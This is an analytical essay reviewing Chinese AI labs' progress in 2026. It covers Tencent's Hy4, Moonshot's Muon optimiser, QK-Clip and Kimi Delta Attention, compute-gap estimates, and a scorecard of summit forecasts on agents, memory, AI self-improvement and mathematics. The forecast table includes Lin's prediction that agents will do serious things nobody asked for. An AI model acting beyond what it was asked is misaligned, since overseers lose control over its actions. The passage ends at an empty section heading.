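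China also took about sixteen years to overtake Tesla, counting from 2009, when it began its main trial subsidies for electric cars. Established carmakers helped somewhat by hesitating, because electric motors threatened to make their expertise in engines worthless. The American AI companies have much less reason to hold back. The comparison makes an eventual Chinese lead seem quite plausible, but Li had asked about the next three to five years.

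### Why Yao still expected OpenAI to open the next paradigm

Earlier in the panel, Li had asked Yao which company in the world was most likely to lead a new paradigm if one emerged in 2027. Yao said it was probably still OpenAI, although commercialisation and other changes had somewhat weakened its ability to innovate.

This answer is compatible with his optimism about China. OpenAI could be the most likely single company with a 30% chance, leaving 70% for everyone else. More importantly, the company that opens a paradigm may not be the one that gets the most out of it. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. If Chinese companies can copy that quickly and then improve on what they copy, one of them could lead by 2029 without discovering anything fundamental.

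Whether that works depends on how often new paradigms arrive. Suppose a Chinese company needs six months to reproduce a new method and another year of better engineering to pull ahead. It will lead more than half the time if a new method appears every four years, but never if one appears every year, because the American companies will have moved on to the next method before it passes them. The company also needs enough compute to copy the method and improve on it. Yao's remark about the "core issue" suggests that he did not want to rely on this route.

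### Tencent's models under Yao

Yao had been at Tencent for only about a month when he spoke, so 2026 is a fair first test of what he could do there. In July, 郑 (2026) reported in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* that Yao had shifted the team behind Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models, from a strong focus on outside rankings to improving the user's experience. The team threw out much of its training data because it did little for the model, and began designing models together with Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot.

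The first result was a preview of Hy3, which Tencent released as an open-weight model in April. The full version followed in July. Hy3 has 295 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them at a time. A preview of its successor, Hy4, came out on 28 August with 770 billion parameters, using 49 billion at a time, according to Dotson's *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (2026). The full Hy4 followed on 4 November, and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that its parameters became available to download on 20 November.

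Between these releases Yao had to answer the complaint that Tencent was slow. In June he told a Tencent conference that the second half of the race was "just starting" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). He compared AI with the personal computer in the 1970s and said that it would be a very bleak world if ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were the only super apps. This argument is closer to Yang Qiang's than to Yao's own in January, because it relies on new markets that nobody yet dominates. Yao also said that companies had to be honest about their shortcomings and patient in correcting them.

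Unlike earlier Hunyuan language models, Hy4 can interpret images and operate a computer's screen and command line. American models could already do both, so Hy4 is a good example of the quick reproduction Yao had described. Ratings of the model vary by evaluator. Li Na (2026), in *姚顺雨带队近一年，腾讯混元追上来了吗？*, a review for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, gives its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as 35, compared with 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 33 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts Anthropic's best model at 65. The index covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 60% of it on questions or answers it keeps private, so developers can't easily train for it.

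Hy4 did better on Agent Arena, which scores models on long tasks that real users give them. In early November, after more than 12,000 sessions, it was the top Chinese model there. Its median cost per task was $0.57, against about $1.47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Arena also ranked Tencent fifth among the world's laboratories, but 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026) pointed out that Hy4 was only 13th among individual models. This is presumably because the laboratories above Tencent have several models each.

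The most favorable results come from Tencent itself, which announced Hy4 as one of the world's leading open-source models (Tencent, 2026). Its press release describes a blind test in which 213 finance professionals judged models on 579 tasks. Hy4 scored 3.04, ahead of DeepSeek's model at 2.97 and both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 2.68. The maximum score was 4, according to Li Na's article. Tencent helped run the test, had trained Hy4 specially for financial work, and published no scores for the leading American models.

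As a test, Li Na asked Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro to build an interactive 3D model of a four-cylinder engine for schools. Both succeeded. Hy4 took 44 minutes and Kimi took 73, even though Hy4 wrote nearly three times as much text. One task isn't enough to tell which model is better, but it shows how an 11-point difference on an index can be hard to notice in ordinary use, which was Yao's complaint about leaderboards.

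His alternative, however, makes progress harder for outsiders to follow. Dotson noted that Tencent reported percentage improvements on game-development tests without releasing the underlying scores. When Yao and his team took questions on Reddit on 21 November, some users complained that the team had not published results on common benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports the team's reasonable reply that models already score so high on these older tests that the results mean little, and that it prefers harder, newer ones.

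The year's work supports Yao's claim that a strong Chinese team can catch up quickly, at least with other Chinese teams. It doesn't yet support a forecast that one will lead, since Hy4 is 30 points behind the best American model on the index. On Reddit, the team acknowledged that Hy4 had a lot of room for improvement, especially in the training after pretraining, and that it tended to think for too long. The next model will be much larger, which will take more compute. A user asked whether Tencent could catch the best models without being able to buy advanced chips freely, and the team replied that it was making the most of what it had.

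## Getting more from less compute: Yang Zhilin's route and Tang Jie's "intelligence efficiency"

Yang Zhilin's keynote was also about making the most of limited chips. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he argued that improving token efficiency and long context would lead to better agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Token efficiency is how much a model improves for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Long context is the ability to use a very long text, such as a record of everything an agent has done on a task.

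Yang explained the value of long context by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of it. The Transformer has little advantage near the start of a text, but much further in it predicts the next token far better because it can still look back at all the earlier text. An agent that makes two or three hundred tool calls, as Yang said Kimi K2 could, spends most of its time far into a long text.

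Token efficiency matters partly because good training text is running short, the reason Moonshot gives in its model report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Training on fewer tokens also saves compute, since each token takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use. K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters on any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

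### Muon

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and an optimiser is the rule for choosing each step. Most developers have used AdamW, which sets the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot, including Yang, adapted it for larger models in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025).

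For a matrix of parameters $W$ with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, the adapted version is:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$$

$$O_t \approx U V^{\top}, \quad \text{where } M_t = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \left( 0.2 \sqrt{\max(A,B)}\; O_t + \lambda W_{t-1} \right)$$

$G_t$ is the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes with each parameter, and $M_t$ is a running total of recent gradients in which old ones fade. Any matrix can be split into directions, with strengths given by $\Sigma$. Muon discards the strengths, so the update is equally large in every direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$ shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

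Suppose $M_t$ is a two-by-two matrix with 10 on the diagonal and 9.9 elsewhere. It has a strength of 19.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. AdamW, simplified to an equal step for every entry, gives a matrix of four 1s, which contains only the strong direction. Muon gives 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which moves the parameters equally far in both directions. The weak direction may reflect something rare in the data, which the model would otherwise learn slowly.

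Finding $U$ and $V$ exactly would take too long, so Muon scales $M_t$ down and repeats a short series of matrix multiplications five times, which brings all the strengths close to 1. Liu and colleagues added the $\lambda$ term because without it some parameters grew too large and Muon's advantage faded in longer runs. Their square-root factor keeps step sizes similar across matrices of different shapes.

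To measure the gain, they trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with each optimiser. They then fitted curves for the loss $L$, a measure of prediction error, against compute $C$:

$$L_{\text{Muon}} = 2.506\, C^{-0.052}, \qquad L_{\text{AdamW}} = 2.608\, C^{-0.054}$$

Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. The comparison was fair to AdamW because the team searched for AdamW's best settings and then reused them for Muon.

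ChinaTalk's summary calls this a twofold gain in token efficiency, but the paper's figure is for compute. The larger models in the experiment also got proportionally more data, so halving the compute means making both the model and the dataset about 28% smaller. The saving may shrink in bigger runs because AdamW's curve falls slightly faster, but the two exponents are so close that rounding could explain much of the difference.

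A larger test gave mixed but mostly good results for Muon. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of Moonlight, a model with about 15 billion parameters, on 1.2 trillion tokens each, one using Muon and the other AdamW. The Muon copy scored 37.2 on the programming test HumanEval, against 29.3 for the AdamW copy. The two scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the AdamW copy scored two points higher on a set of reasoning problems.

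Other developers have since confirmed that Muon works. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the American company Essential AI, reports that Muon offers a better trade-off between compute and training time than AdamW, especially when the model processes a lot of data at each step. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on two of Nvidia's model designs, in runs of up to about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. That result is weaker than a twofold saving, and K2's training run was about sixty times larger. Training a second K2 with AdamW would show whether Muon halves the compute needed at that scale, but few companies would pay for it.

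There was also some doubt about how much overhead Muon itself would add. *Dion* (2025) warned that the existing software would repeat some of Muon's calculations on many chips in a model of 405 billion parameters. The overhead now looks small. When NVIDIA tested K2's training on 256 of its GB300 chips, switching from AdamW to Muon reduced the useful work per chip by about 2%.

### Keeping a large run stable

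Muon did cause trouble in larger models. Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets one token use information from other tokens. The model gives every token a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, and the attention logit for a pair of tokens is $q \cdot k / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. An exponential function turns the logits into shares of attention, so a token whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much attention.

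When Moonshot used Muon to train a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logits quickly passed 1,000. At that level the loss often jumps suddenly, and sometimes training never recovers. The company's remedy, QK-Clip, checks every attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer makes in parallel) after each training step. If the largest logit $S_{\max}$ in a head is above a threshold $\tau$, it multiplies that head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where

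$$\gamma = \tau / S_{\max}$$

Moonshot set $\tau$ at 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, $\gamma$ is 0.25, so the query and key weights are both halved, which brings the logit down to 100. Heads whose logits don't exceed 100 are left unchanged. K2's heads share part of their keys, so in practice the procedure leaves the shared part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full $\gamma$.

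K2's largest logits rose to 100, stayed there for a while and began to settle lower after about 30% of training. The loss never jumped suddenly across all 15.5 trillion training tokens. This stability also saves compute, because a developer whose run goes wrong has to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the work.

Moonshot also saved compute elsewhere in K2. Most of the model's layers contain 384 small networks, called experts, and use eight of them for each token. In small experiments, models with this 48-to-1 ratio reached a given loss with 1.69 times less compute than models with an 8-to-1 ratio. Moonshot also used half as many attention heads as DeepSeek's V3 model. Doubling the number would have lowered the loss by about 1% at most, but raised the compute needed to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

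To get more out of scarce text, the company had a language model reword it. An early version of K2 correctly answered 28.9% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge after training once on each of ten rewordings of the same text, compared with 23.8% after training ten times on the original.

### A memory of fixed size

Ordinary attention takes a lot of compute in long texts because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to store the keys and values (the information each token can pass on) for every token so far, which uses up the chip's memory.

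In Moonshot's next design, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, replaced most of this with a memory matrix $S$ that stays the same size however long the text is. It relies on the delta rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t \left( v_t - S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t \right)^{\top}$$

The model looks up the new key $k_t$ in the memory, compares the result with the new value $v_t$ and corrects the difference. $\beta_t$ sets how much of the difference is corrected. Suppose a document lists a meeting at three o'clock and later changes the time to four. A simpler memory that only adds new information would return a mixture of the two times. With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length 1, the delta rule replaces three with four.

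Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the version in Kimi Linear, also lets old information fade:

$$S_t = \left( I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top} \right) \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Each number in $\alpha_t$ controls how quickly one row of the memory fades. An earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, used a single rate for the whole memory, so it could not keep one kind of information while dropping another.

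If keys and values have 128 numbers each, $S$ contains 16,384 numbers. Ordinary attention over a million tokens would store 256 million numbers for the same head. Moonshot's models already compress what they store, so the real difference is smaller but still large.

But a memory of fixed size eventually loses information, which was Yang's complaint about LSTMs. Kimi Linear therefore keeps full attention in one layer out of four. Since only those layers store more as the text grows, memory use falls by up to 75%. Zhang and colleagues tested the design in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them in use at a time. It did better than a full-attention model with the same training, and at a million tokens it produced output up to six times as fast.

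ChinaTalk's summary of the keynote reports a speedup of six to ten times, which is more than the paper supports. The speedup also depends heavily on context length. It is about four times at 128,000 tokens, according to Moonshot's project page for *Kimi Linear*, while at 4,000 tokens the two designs run at similar speeds.

Muon reduces the compute needed to train a model, whereas KDA mainly reduces the compute needed to run one on long tasks. KDA helps with Lin Junyang's problem, because chips that finish customers' requests sooner can then be used for research. It won't help if customers use agents much more because they are cheaper.

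### What changed in Kimi K3

Moonshot combined these methods at full scale in Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with KDA in 69 layers and full attention in 24. Moonshot also changed Muon to treat each attention head separately.

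Another addition, Attention Residuals, changes how information passes between layers. In most Transformers, each layer adds its output to a running total. In K3, a layer can give more weight to the earlier layers whose output is most useful to it. According to Raschka, this makes the model slightly better and raises the cost of training by about 4%.

Moonshot puts K3's combined efficiency gain over K2, including from better data and training methods, at about 2.5 times, and it used that gain to build a larger model. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, according to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), so processing a token takes about three times as much computation as in K2. DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses only 49 billion at a time, as genaiassembling points out in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was still behind the best American models overall.

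K3 may also help address Yao Shunyu's worry about software for Chinese chips. Late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Moonshot's kernel tests included chips from an unnamed alternative to Nvidia. In another experiment, K3 spent 48 hours designing a small chip for a tiny model built like itself. This resembles Lin's idea of designing models and chips together, but the chip worked only in simulation and used 45-nanometre technology, which was new around 2008.

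### Tang's "intelligence efficiency"

Tang Jie turned to efficiency because he doubted how much further scaling would help. He said on the panel that developers had gone from perhaps 10 to 30 terabytes of training data and might go to 100, but he wondered how much they would gain and at what cost. They might spend one or two billion (he named no currency) and get very little. He thought aggressive reinforcement learning still brought returns, though smaller ones. He therefore proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the extra intelligence a developer gets for each extra unit of investment.

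He did not say how to measure intelligence, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers one way. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests into a single scale, assuming that a score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

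They then related capability $C_m$ to training compute $F$:

$$C_m = k \ln F + b$$

Here $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms, and the average estimate of $k$ is 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 to capability, whatever the starting point. Going from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ operations adds as much as going from $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$, but takes ten times as much additional compute. If the algorithms don't change, intelligence efficiency falls tenfold with every tenfold increase in scale, so Tang's doubt is well founded.

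It is less clear whether the larger run is worth the money. Ho and colleagues also related their scale to how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. An extra 0.39 corresponds to tasks about four times as long. A developer might be willing to pay ten times as much for a model that can do a day's work instead of two hours', particularly if, as Yao said, businesses want the best model available.

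A model can also do well on Tang's measure without being in the lead. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI. Kanitkar said that in the work Larridin tracks, Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models, which were still better at the most complex tasks.

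### How many months a tenfold shortage costs

Better algorithms have long been reducing the need for compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimate a reduction of about sixfold a year.

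At that rate, algorithms alone would make up for a tenfold shortage of compute in about 1.3 years ($\ln 10 / \ln 6$) and a hundredfold shortage in 2.6 years. If the best Chinese model is seven or eight months behind, as some public comparisons suggest, the same calculation gives a shortage of only about threefold, well below Lin's estimate of tenfold to a hundredfold.

Most of this mismatch comes from comparing two different things. The 1.3 years is how long a laboratory would need to reach today's best American level if its compute never grew. A lag is how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have now reached. American models have improved through both extra compute and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 a year on their scale, while algorithms alone would have added about 0.30.

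A tenfold shortage of training compute leaves a model 0.39 behind, which the best models gain in about eight months. So a Chinese laboratory with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the compute would be about eight months behind, as long as both sides' compute grew at the same rate. With a hundredth of the compute, it would be about 17 months behind.

These results depend on $k$, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The table shows both calculations for each family.

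| Source of the estimate | $k$ | Yearly gain from algorithms | Time for algorithms alone to offset a tenfold shortage | Expected lag with a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 17 months | 9 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 20 months | 10 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |

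The expected lag varies much less than the time for algorithms alone. The full uncertainty range for yearly algorithmic gains is wider still, from none to 50-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, algorithms would take 2.1 years to offset a tenfold compute shortage. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain between K2 and K3, released a year apart, implies 2.5 years. But Moonshot was describing its own training, while Ho and colleagues' figure covers anything that raises test scores for a given amount of training compute.

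A lag of seven or eight months is therefore about what one would expect if Chinese companies had a tenth of the training compute and algorithms as good as the American ones. If the shortage is closer to a hundredfold, there must be another reason they appear so close. They may have better algorithms, public tests may overstate how close they are, or they may have trained on the outputs of American models and so benefited indirectly from American compute.

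The compute shortage may also be smaller for a single training run than for China as a whole. Suppose Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, about twice K2's total, and an American rival used $10^{26}$ operations to train its best model. Both figures are invented. K3's pretraining would have taken about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about a fifth of the American company's total.

### Who gains from published methods

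One objection to Yang's route is that Moonshot publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too. Nvidia, for example, has already added Muon to its Megatron training software. If a method doubles what a chip can achieve and everyone uses it, a laboratory with 10 chips and a rival with 100 have the equivalent of 20 and 200. The ratio between them stays the same, as does the difference in capability on Ho and colleagues' scale. The leading American developers keep more of their own methods secret, so Chinese companies may give away more than they get back.

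They do get American research in return, though. Jordan and his colleagues in the United States developed Muon, and researchers at MIT and Nvidia had published Gated DeltaNet before Moonshot improved on it. Raschka notes that the expert layers in K3 are essentially those of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories found more efficient forms of attention because they had less compute. Given where these methods came from, it seems more likely that scarcity made the laboratories quicker to develop the idea and use it in their largest models.

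Publishing also lets Chinese companies use one another's research instead of repeating it, which helps a lot when they have few chips to spare for experiments. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaced K3's 24 full-attention layers with layers that use a DeepSeek method, in which the model selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to. Raschka also lists a Zhipu model, GLM-5.3-Flash, that combines Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's method.

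But finding more efficient methods also takes experiments, so Lin's argument about research compute applies to efficiency too. Moonshot trained a series of models to measure Muon's advantage, a 53-billion-parameter model in which the problem with the logits appeared, and a 48-billion-parameter model to test KDA.

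## What the speakers expected of AI in 2026, and what happened

Tang's doubts about scaling led him to predict that a new paradigm would "definitely emerge" in 2026. He argued that innovation comes when heavy spending brings smaller and smaller returns.

Yao and Lin also made forecasts, and Li, the moderator, passed on one he had heard from researchers. Most of the forecasts were loosely worded, so the table gives a reasonable test for each. The quotations come from ChinaTalk's translation.

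| Speaker | Forecast | A reasonable test |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Agents do one to two weeks of human work in 2026 | An agent finishes 40- to 80-hour tasks at least half the time without help |
| Tang | Chat gives way to agents that can do a whole occupation | An employer can hand over an entire job |
| Tang | A new paradigm will "definitely emerge" in 2026, perhaps from continual learning, memory or multimodality | Other developers adopt a new basic method, as they did with reinforcement learning |
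| Lin | Memory needs at least another year | Nobody releases a system before January 2027 that understands a returning user as an old friend would |
| Yao | Self-learning has already begun and will be gradual | Models measurably help to improve themselves, without a sudden jump |
| Tang | 2026 "might be an explosive year" for AI in science | Specialists accept major results that AI found |
| Lin | Agents will act on their own initiative, so their behaviour will matter more than their words | Agents do serious things that nobody asked for |
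| Lin | Agents move into the physical world over three to five years | A general model directs robots through experiments and uses the results |

### How long a task agents can finish

Li said that agents could already work in the background for three to five hours and do what would take a person one or two days. This was generous by the measure of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. A week before the summit, the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes.

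Four days after the summit, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, the bottom of Li's range. By March she thought she had been too cautious, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a person would take to do them.

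In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the figures for the two Claude models imply a horizon of roughly 35 to 60 hours by early December, or about a week's work. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a consistent error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would widen the range to between 15 and 140 hours.

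The trend may also overstate recent progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so models advanced through that range easily. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling of the time horizon is harder to achieve.

Agents do much worse on real work. The best evidence is OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. They completed 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%.

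A week of work is harder than a day's because mistakes accumulate. During the panel, Yang Qiang had said the same of agents working in a chain. If an agent has a 35% chance of completing each day's work and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete five days in a row about once in 190 attempts.

The agent can do much more when a person corrects it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the series, announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

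Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete with 80% reliability. The estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from which tasks researchers choose to give agents. The success rate understates progress if researchers give better agents harder tasks, and overstates progress if they learn which tasks agents are good at. OpenAI warned that its mix of tasks had changed.

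Li's forecast may therefore have come true for software tasks that a program can check, if succeeding about half the time is enough. In ordinary research, agents still could not do a full day's work without help.

### From chat to whole jobs

Tang gave up on chat partly because of Zhipu's experience. In Geopolitechs' version of the panel, he recalls that Zhipu rushed to launch a chatbot in 2023, but about a dozen large models were already on the market, and none had as many users as its maker had hoped. He concluded that chat alone doesn't solve real problems, and at the start of 2025 the company bet on coding instead. Du reported that the speakers generally agreed that chat was nearing its limits.

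People who build AI have moved from chat to agents. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400, partly because researchers were using more expensive models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked.

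OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep these agents. The median answer was either 40% of their team's people or 30% of its compute. This suggests that they value a given share of compute more than the same share of staff, which supports Lin's view of what limits research.

Tang's larger claim was that an AI able to complete long tasks would have mastered an occupation. AI hasn't mastered AI research, where high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produced. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

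METR tested this kind of judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

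Yang Qiang expected agents to develop in four stages, defined by whether people or the AI set the goals and make the plans. At the summit, he thought people still did both. By the autumn, agents were making many of the plans, but people still chose the goals.

### The missing paradigm

Tang complained that adding anything new to a model meant retraining the base model and then repeating much of the reinforcement learning. He wanted models to keep new knowledge, and compared this with people's short-term, working and long-term memory. He thought that even long-term memory was not really knowledge until someone recorded it for others. If what he knew never reached Wikipedia, he said, it might be gone in a hundred years. He hoped to give models this recorded level of memory too.

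Yao warned that people might not recognise such a breakthrough. People could easily imagine what success in reasoning would look like, such as a model's score on mathematics problems rising from 10 to 80. But he didn't know what test should convince anyone if a company announced in 2026 or 2027 that its model could teach itself. He suggested a trading system that made a lot of money, or a solution to a scientific problem that people had failed to solve.

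By December 2026, the advances that companies had described still came mainly from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited their coding agent with key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Moonshot's new attention design makes a known kind of model cheaper to run. In July, Tang still listed models that train themselves as a goal.

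So Tang was probably wrong to be certain. He could still be right if a laboratory has found a method and kept it secret. When METR studied Anthropic's research in October, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped competitors.

Lin was more cautious. ChatGPT had been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations since April 2025, but he thought existing memory systems only recalled events. An AI that used his name every time didn't seem any smarter to him. He wanted one that understood him immediately, like an old friend, and thought this was at least a year away. Yang Qiang added that more memory isn't always better, since too much of it had introduced noise and interfered with reasoning in his early experiments. He wondered whether models might need something like sleep to clear out the noise.

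The year covered by Lin's prediction ends on 10 January 2027, and he looks likely to be right. An agent that understood its user like an old friend would not need correcting in most of its longer tasks. But his standard depends partly on how a system feels to use, so some users may think a system has already met it.

### Models that help to improve themselves

Yao thought self-learning had already begun. He said that ChatGPT was learning from its users' conversations, that the programming tool Cursor retrained its models every few hours on new user data, and that Claude had written 95% of its own project's code. The Claude example is different, because a model can write code for its successor without learning anything itself. But 2026 produced more evidence for this kind of self-improvement than for any other.

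Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate, which is a reason to be careful with it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past on clearly defined tasks, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI sped up progress about 1.7 times ($1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$), enough to fit a year's progress into seven months. METR had no comparison group, though, and faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not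 carry over to research with vaguer goals.

Yao expected gradual change, not a sudden leap. So far he has been right, in that agents have taken over the work task by task, but going from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast. Lifland and colleagues now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early results from a new test. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, so better measurements may not settle the matter soon.

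Lin doubted that an automated AI researcher would need much self-learning, because training models might become a standard procedure. The autumn figures fit his view. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, which doesn't require remembering the previous run, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models.

He also thought that the technology was advancing linearly and that only people's experience of it was exponential. Both can be true, because the best models' steady yearly gain on Ho and colleagues' capability scale corresponds to a roughly sevenfold increase in the length of tasks they can complete. That is a doubling about every four months, close to what METR found. If METR is right about Anthropic, however, the company's progress is no longer linear even on the underlying scale.

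### Science and mathematics

Tang's forecast about science was his most successful, at least for mathematics. In January, OpenAI (2026) quoted Kevin Weil, the head of its science team, as saying that AI was increasingly a collaborator for scientists but that it was still early. On 6 October the company released a large set of results from an internal model, many with versions that a computer can check. OpenAI describes them as progress on long-standing open problems in fields including geometry, cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are for computers).

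Two of the most important appear in "The Mathocalypse", a blog post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems where finding the best answer takes too long, so people settle for a good one. An example is dividing a social network into two groups with as many friendships as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The proof means that guaranteeing anything better is as hard as solving a huge family of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

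The other result, known as L = BPL, shows that a computer with very little memory can solve the same problems with or without random choices.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. But the main results go far beyond what "collaborator" suggested in January. The model also passed one of Yao's suggested tests for self-learning by solving problems that people could not. The results don't show that the model taught itself, so the test turned out to be a poor one.

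Such an explosion is easiest in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof quickly. Lin used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to explain why other sciences are harder. Someone still has to do experiments to turn its predictions into drugs.

### Behaviour and responsibility

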